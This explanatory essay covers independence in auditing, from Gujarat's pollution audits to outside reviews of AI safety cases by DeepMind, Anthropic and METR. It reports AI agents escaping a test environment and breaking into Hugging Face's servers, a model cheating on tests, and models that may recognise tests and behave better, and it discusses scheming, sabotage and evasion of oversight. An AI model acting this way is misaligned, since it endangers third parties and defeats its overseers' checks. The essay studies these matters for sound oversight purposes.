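Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four changes had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but all the auditors under the new system became eligible for it at once, so something else could have caused the jump. They also argue the changes depend on one another. If the fee were too low to cover the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still skip measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would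 still bring in business, even with back-checks. A tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

Before the new safeguards succeeded, Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant and threatened to revoke dishonest auditors' certificates. Neither rule produced honest reports while the plant chose and paid the auditor.

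### How far the result carries over to AI

An auditor hired by the party it audits has a conflict of interest, and this can easily arise in different kinds of auditing. Duflo and colleagues knew of no auditing market in which the audited party does not hire the auditor directly. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

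The measurements carry over to AI less well. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team with the same equipment could repeat a reading within days. AI has few limits of that kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model because they asked it different questions, or because one worked harder to draw out what it can do. A back-check would catch an evaluator who had invented results but would be much less useful against one who had chosen an easy test.

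Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors, with 42 firms in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on testing the safety of frontier AI, most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. With so few testers, random assignment could send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model for deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

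The experiment is good evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the auditor's reports, but weaker evidence about how much any particular remedy would improve AI evaluations.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier AI companies called in September 2026 for controlling the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. These evaluators work inside a company, with access much like an employee's, but belong to an outside organisation.

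More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a public letter on how this should work, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations, and one of them, the nonprofit Transluce, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. A frontier AI company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
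2. Companies should bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may redact sensitive material, such as trade secrets and private data, but only through a process with a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board.
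4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the senior employees who do similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

These conditions let the company choose its evaluators. A company could meet all five and still prefer evaluators who ask easy questions. It could also pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on their findings.

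Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to get a lenient review, because it would have to find several lenient ones, and public disagreement between them would alert outsiders. But the signatories want the organisations spread "across a range of priority risk areas". If one evaluator tests whether an AI system helps with cyberattacks and another tests whether it helps with biological weapons, they will have little to disagree about. Even two evaluators that examine the same risk may share assumptions and miss the same faults.

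The signatories point to the AEF-1 standard as one example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt. The Forum published it in December 2025 as a checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The letter cites early adoption by three organizations that helped found the Forum: Transluce, SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

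Joe Bak-Coleman has argued on a personal blog that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the funders and board members they share, and the staff who have moved between evaluators and AI companies. One example is Page Hedley, who signed the letter as head of the standards group Guidelight and used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

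The second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises AEF-1 itself. Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. In an invented example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation firm. Their father, who was pitched as an investor in the company, pays for the firm through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

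These objections show that the standard might allow biased reviews. Shared funders and former jobs are good reasons to look for bias, but they don't prove that anyone softened a finding. Banning everyone with such ties would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work.

### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues propose audit rules stricter than disclosure alone. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should not also sell it consulting. People who move between an auditor and an AI company should observe a cooling-off period first. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would presumably get more work if frontier AI audits became common, but they would also have to follow the rules.

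The rules make some allowance for the shortage of experts. For example, someone who recently left the audited company could answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. Audit firms should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields have set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client, but so few companies build frontier AI that a specialist auditor might struggle to stay below that.

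The harder problem is payment by the company under review, which Brundage and colleagues call "auditee pays". AI evaluators now get most of their money from philanthropy and the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues agree that a fee should not depend on the result, but they do not think this is enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

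They list several alternatives without choosing one, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works:

- Insurers could pay. They have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, although they might care less about harms that their policies do not cover.
- A regulator could pay auditors from a common fund, an arrangement close to Gujarat's.
- Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay. They would want to know about faults that affect them, but perhaps not about risks to everybody else.
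- The whole industry could pay a levy, run by an industry body or an independent one. An industry body might prefer auditors who cause little trouble.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The most direct answer since then is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help finance them with fees from AI companies, and decide which auditor reviews which company.

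The clearinghouse would take both selection and payment out of the audited company's hands, as the Gujarat experiment did. But the fee is optional, whereas the plants in Gujarat had to follow the new rules. A company with something to hide might stay out unless customers, insurers or lawmakers gave it a reason to join.

Government control can also make auditors less independent. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a clearinghouse to supervise private auditors, partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies less expert and more open to partisan influence. That influence could also reach a federal clearinghouse, so auditors who are independent of the company they review could still face pressure from the administration.

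### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 exposed a problem that rules about evaluators do not solve. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI defended the dismissals. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Chan reported for the Associated Press that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and cited an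 investigation that had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety and said they feared that its communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

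Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company is entitled to keep some information confidential, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to an evaluator. But if staff do not know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably tell evaluators less, whichever account is correct.

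The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published three weeks earlier, asked for candid conversations between evaluators and staff, but its condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators. METR could meet every condition of independence and still learn less next time because employees are afraid to talk. Written rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would help protect staff, and also make it easier for a company to show that somebody had broken the rules.

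### Knowledge and dependence

Some of the best-qualified reviewers of a frontier model have worked on one or spent months inside the company that built it. They know which records to ask for and can tell when an answer is incomplete. An outsider may be harder to influence, but may also be easier to mislead without that knowledge.

The same closeness gives the company influence over the reviewer. Developers can decide whether an evaluator sees the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may implicitly pressure evaluators to avoid findings that could endanger their access. The influence may also be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can greatly improve auditing. But those auditors spent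 only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might share an office with the designers for months.

One remedy is to give reviewers a right to access, in standard contracts or in law, so that the company can't withdraw it at will. This deals with the fear of losing access, but not with friendships, the prospect of future jobs or a gradual habit of seeing problems as the company sees them. Cooling-off periods help with the problem of future jobs, but they also exclude people with recent knowledge, in a field where a year-old model may already be obsolete.

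Another way to protect a reviewer's independence is to fix the test before anyone sees the results. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes how the school's assessors of medical AI products settle the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before they review a system's answers. The applicant can correct factual mistakes but has no control over the ratings. This precaution takes little effort, and it would have protected the finding about dangerous doses from a reviewer tempted to recount the borderline answers. It works less well for an open-ended investigation, because an evaluator who discovers something unexpected inside a company needs to be able to change the plan.

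A more promising answer is to use two reviewers, one who works closely with the company and another who has no relationship to protect and repeats a sample of the first reviewer's work. The engineering colleges in Gujarat had roughly this second role. The rules barred them from auditing the same plants themselves, so they had no business there to lose. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit to check its quality. This answer has the best evidence, although the Gujarat experiment never tested back-checks on their own. The main obstacle is finding a second reviewer who knows enough, since many of the people qualified to repeat an AI evaluation work for organisations that want access to the same companies.

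The table below scores four arrangements on the six conditions, based on their rules rather than on how well particular reviewers behave. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because failing even one condition can make a finding unreliable.

| Condition | The company's own review team | Auditor hired by the company | Embedded evaluator on the Forum's terms | Assigned auditor with pooled pay, as in Gujarat |
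|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | No: the company pays their salaries | No: the company pays the fee | Partly: the company may pay, but not for a particular result | Yes |
| Selection | No | No | No: the company chooses whom to embed | Yes |
| Past involvement | No: they may be checking colleagues' work or their own | Depends on the firm | Partly: evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts | Partly: an auditor may have worked for the plant before |
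| Control over publication | No | Depends on the contract | Mostly: the company can redact some material | Partly: the report goes straight to the regulator |
| Protection from retaliation | Weak: the company can dismiss them | Weak: the company can hire somebody else next year | Partly: the terms forbid it, but somebody has to enforce them | Mostly: the plant cannot replace the auditor |

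## How outside reviewers find faults that designers miss

A reviewer could meet all six conditions of independence and still find nothing. Independence removes reasons to hide a fault, but it doesn't explain why an outsider would notice one that the designers missed. There are four likely explanations: designers test only for failures they can imagine, share unwritten assumptions, gain from approval, and get used to odd results.

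Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from psychology and other industries. For AI, the most useful evidence is a few published reviews in which outsiders examined a company's argument that its model was safe.

### Four reasons designers miss faults

People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each one caused the failure. Some people got a version without several major causes, such as a flat battery. They should have assigned all the failures due to the missing causes to the category for other problems, but they assigned only a fraction of them. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Designers who write a list of tests are in a similar position, because the list can look complete even when it leaves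 out a possible failure.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that the teams testing AI inside companies consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who tend to look for failures they can picture from their own position. In December 2021, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Most adults would have ignored the suggestion, so an adult tester might not have thought to look for it. An outsider who works with children could ask which instructions would be dangerous if a child obeyed them.

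Designers often know the system best, and an outsider may never think of a fault that depends on some obscure part of the code. However, the mechanics' expertise did not help them notice the missing causes. A stronger argument against relying on outsiders is that the company could hire a child psychologist itself, since this explanation favours testers with different experience, whoever employs them. Williams and Scurrell call self-evaluation "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety, but they cite a collection of harms and did not compare inside and outside testers on the same system.

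Unstated assumptions are harder for a design team to fix on its own. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine what the taps sounded like without it. Designers who have worked together for a year may likewise all read a phrase such as "internal use" the same way and not notice its other meanings, while an outsider has to ask what it means.

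Many of the questions outside reviewers ask will have good answers that nobody wrote down, so a gap in a document is not necessarily a fault in the system. Reviewers can also share the designers' assumptions, especially if they trained in the same field or used to work for the same companies.

The pollution auditors in Gujarat showed how badly a reviewer's income can distort a report. People can also mislead themselves without meaning to. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, participants read the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those on the injured rider's side predicted larger awards than those on the other side. The gap was much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading.

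Designers want to launch the system, so they favor a passing result before testing begins. An outsider can decide what would count as a failure before seeing the results, and can look for reasons to refuse approval. But a reviewer who finds nothing has little to publish and may be tempted to exaggerate small problems. Designers also have a good reason to find serious faults early, since a failure after launch could harm them much more.

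The fourth explanation, that people get used to anomalies, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no erosion. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable to reviewers. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". A newcomer who compared the seals with the original specification might have noticed how far the standard had moved.

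However, a newcomer may also struggle to tell a warning sign from a harmless quirk. In the Challenger case, engineers at the company that made the boosters had noticed the fault and argued against flying the night before the launch, but their managers overruled them. Challenger is therefore at least as good an argument for giving reviewers power as for bringing in outsiders.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

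A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. A model with such aims is *misaligned*. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini was free of them, which would be difficult. It argued instead that the model was not capable enough to do severe harm even if it had them. In outline, the argument goes:

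1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth or lacks enough situational awareness.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to dispute a premise or show that its terms are too vague to test.

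*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, for a combined total of roughly four person-months.

The reviewers first studied how safety cases work in other industries. Each then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts before the group discussed them, to guard against groupthink. Two reviewers checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. Others looked for counter-examples, read the sources DeepMind had cited and worked out how the model might cause harm. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case did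 not justify using the model.

Many of the concerns in the final review were already in the team's pooled notes from the first reading. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them immediately. When the team reread the notes at the end, it also found a few significant doubts that nobody had followed up. One was that the safety case treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partially capable of it.

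### What the reviewers found

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", though another of its papers described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues thought DeepMind should at least say what scale of harm its argument covered, since a reviewer cannot test a claim of safety without knowing what would disprove it. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

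The safety case also contained no model of the system in use. It did not specify whether "AI model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini together with its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The difference matters because a mistake in a system used by billions could do far more damage, so a reviewer would want stronger evidence before approving it. DeepMind's staff presumably knew what they meant, and this looks like the kind of unstated assumption that people inside an organisation stop noticing.

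The most important objection was to the first premise. DeepMind supported it by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short passage comparing AI with human employees, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

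They then offered two counter-examples, neither of which involved stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change reached a critical system and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

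CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, but it would then have to narrow its claim and find evidence for the narrower version. The CrowdStrike failure disproves the sentence as DeepMind wrote it and casts some doubt on the version it may have intended.

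The reviewers also found the sources on situational awareness too weak. DeepMind cited two works as expert support for the claim that a model would need at least "basic" awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers thought these works supported only the claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, and did not establish a minimum level needed for severe harm.

For the second premise, Barrett and colleagues examined what DeepMind's tests could prove by asking whether the results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. The ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C) measures this, where E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose a model that lacks some ability would fail a test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and a failure is strong evidence that the ability is missing. But if the test is so unlike real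 work that a capable model would fail it 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.2 and a failure is very weak evidence.

Those numbers are only an illustration. The reviewers published none of their own because they thought any figures would be too subjective. Instead, they used categories from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks such stealth in actual use, which the safety case needed to show. The evidence on situational awareness followed the same pattern.

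The reviewers also questioned how long the argument would hold. DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors to the tested models for about four months. But situational awareness and good planning make an AI product more useful, so the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The safety case did not specify what result would show that it no longer applied.

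### Limits of the DeepMind review

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Some of the documents the reviewers found missing, such as a model of the system or a full hazard analysis, may exist inside the company. Asking DeepMind a few questions might have settled several objections, or shown that the problems were more serious than they looked. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending time reconstructing it.

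The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. The document that accompanied Gemini's release cited it, but DeepMind's later safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards they would expect for a decision to deploy a system capable of severe harm. If it was a research paper, some of their criticisms are unfair, because few research papers include the kind of records needed to certify an aircraft. The reviewers praised the safety case for setting out its argument and possible weaknesses more openly than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

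The review also had no comparison group, so we do not know how many of these gaps six DeepMind employees would have found with the same method and the same four person-months. DeepMind had already listed some weaknesses in its reliance on human oversight, and one of the three counter-cases builds on that list. The reviewers had an interest in a good result, because the paper promotes outside review and one of its authors, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method they used. The review shows that a small team of outsiders can find substantial gaps in a published argument, but not that DeepMind's staff had missed them.

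### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude models. METR saw non-public material and could ask staff questions. Its reviews record some of the changes Anthropic made in response.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and data from earlier tests.

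METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked the company to confirm each one. One assumption concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic relied on as evidence of what the model was doing. That evidence becomes less reliable if training rewards or punishes what the model writes there. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

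METR could not have found this mistake alone, because Anthropic held the records. But Anthropic does not seem to have checked its answer thoroughly until an outsider asked for details. This is the clearest example in these reviews of an outsider's question exposing an insider's wrong assumption.

The main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. METR thought a model might recognise a test more easily than Anthropic had allowed for and behave better as a result. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. Between an earlier draft of METR's review and the published version, the number of issues fell from 23 to 12, and the number of significant ones from six to three. Anthropic's revisions account for much of the difference, though some of the 12 were new.

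METR still agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic largely agreed with METR and the internal review but did not endorse every concern. It suggested that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

Anthropic's internal team reviewed the same report, but its review doesn't fully supply the comparison group missing from the DeepMind review, because METR had read a draft of the internal review. If both teams raised a problem, METR might have noticed it independently or picked it up from the draft.

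### The March 2026 review

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and shared a draft review, and Anthropic revised its report in early March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after the revision, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages.

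METR dropped some other objections because Anthropic answered them privately. For example, Anthropic had reported that the model now refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why, and withdrew its objection once Anthropic explained. Anthropic knew the reason but had left it out of the document, and the public still does not have it. Some gaps in DeepMind's safety case may also be things DeepMind knows but did not write down.

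Insiders supplied some of the criticism too. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

The largest remaining dispute was over small incidents. METR collected examples of bad behaviour by Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's documents, other researchers' work and its own tests. In one set of tests, METR found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not tested or checked the two models in exactly the same way. None of this amounted to a dangerous hidden goal, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the behaviours, so METR argued that it might have missed worse ones too. METR said it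 was "uncertain" whether the model could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low, though not negligible. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers would not have had that evidence before launch.

### A survey of sixteen employees

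Anthropic also had to show in its report that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to take over AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

A separate document that Anthropic published with the model gave a fuller account. Three employees first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted all 16 answers as negative. In March, METR objected that contacting the five might have pressured them to change their minds, though it accepted that they had all done so.

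METR revisited the survey in another review in May, after Anthropic shared the questions and more information about the follow-up. One of the five respondents had never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic said that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR (2026) objected to counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR's own statement in March had therefore also been wrong, and its independence had not helped it catch the error until it knew more about the individual answers.

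Another flaw in the questions was that the most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at an alarming 40%, the survey would still have produced 16 negative answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also criticised the survey for asking about abilities "we don't expect to see", wording that could encourage employees to underrate the model.

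Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. One would expect this from people who hoped for a particular result, but it could also happen innocently, since people tend to ask about surprising answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey and published an updated review without that criticism, but recommended that readers consult the original.

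### What the reviewers had to take on trust

METR's access had limits. In the first review, it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. It planned to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI, and consider the lowest to be the best that current practice achieves. Auditors at the lower levels depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet technically feasible.

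Anthropic also had the right to veto the reviews of March and May 2026, but did not use it. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic had the same right that October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined its August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its check.

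That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, aimed at closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

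The public can check much less of this work. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help its competitors make faster progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

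## What outside review found in government and business systems

Reviewers of DeepMind's and Anthropic's documents were looking for weak arguments about disasters that had not happened. Outsiders have also examined systems that hospitals, companies and governments were already using, where a fault can leave patients untreated or families in debt. Five of these cases are well known. Most of the findings date from before 2025, and several of the systems have since changed or been shut down, so the cases are better evidence about outside review than about today's AI.

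### Commercial face analysis

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labelled a photographed face as male or female. They published little about its accuracy, and none of their documentation gave results on the existing tests for this task. Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Even a good result might have meant little, because one set of test photographs, released by the US government, covered 500 people, of whom only 22 were darker-skinned women. Software that got all 22 wrong and everybody else right would have scored 95.6%.

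Joy Buolamwini, then a master's student at MIT, began studying the problem in 2016 after face detection systems had trouble with her own face, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. About half came from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, and the rest from Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries have many women in parliament, and the two groups' populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers then ran the portraits through all three products and counted the mistakes.

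| Error rate, 2017 | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test but accounted for well over half of each product's mistakes. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were sharp and consistent. There, Microsoft's software got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes. The researchers did not blame skin colour alone, since the training photographs may also have included too few faces of certain shapes, or too few of the ways people in different places present themselves as men or women.

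The reviewers were not complete outsiders. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product performed best. But the researchers let others download the photographs, so anyone who suspected favouritism could repeat the test.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Their overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, with the largest improvement for darker-skinned women. The retest also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, about as bad as the named companies' results a year earlier.

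The retest shows that companies could shrink the gap within months, so the first results were not due to some unavoidable difficulty of the task. It doesn't show whether naming companies made them improve faster, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and we don't know how much either had improved by 2018. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, and could have tuned their software to portraits like those in the test without improving as much on ordinary photographs.

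Busuioc (2020) noted in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that by late 2020 IBM had left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended police use of their products. The error rates above are for software from 2017 and 2018 and don't measure the accuracy of face analysis now.

### A health score that predicted costs

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. One widely used product gave each patient a risk score. Its designers trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, presumably because costs are easy to measure and sick people's care usually costs more.

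In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the health of Black and White patients to whom the software had given the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. The obvious check, comparing predicted costs with actual ones, could have missed this unfairness even if done for every racial group, because the fault lay in the choice of what to predict.

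The explanation is unequal access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one lives far from a clinic and sees a doctor half as often. That person's care costs less, so they get a lower score, and the extra help goes to the person who was already getting more care.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. For every 1,000 places, 465 would go to Black patients instead of 177, so the bias was excluding more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified.

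The 46.5% figure is an estimate of what a corrected score would do, not a record of what hospitals did afterwards. A score that predicts illness instead of cost could still inherit some of the same bias if it is trained on recorded diagnoses, because doctors cannot diagnose people they never see.

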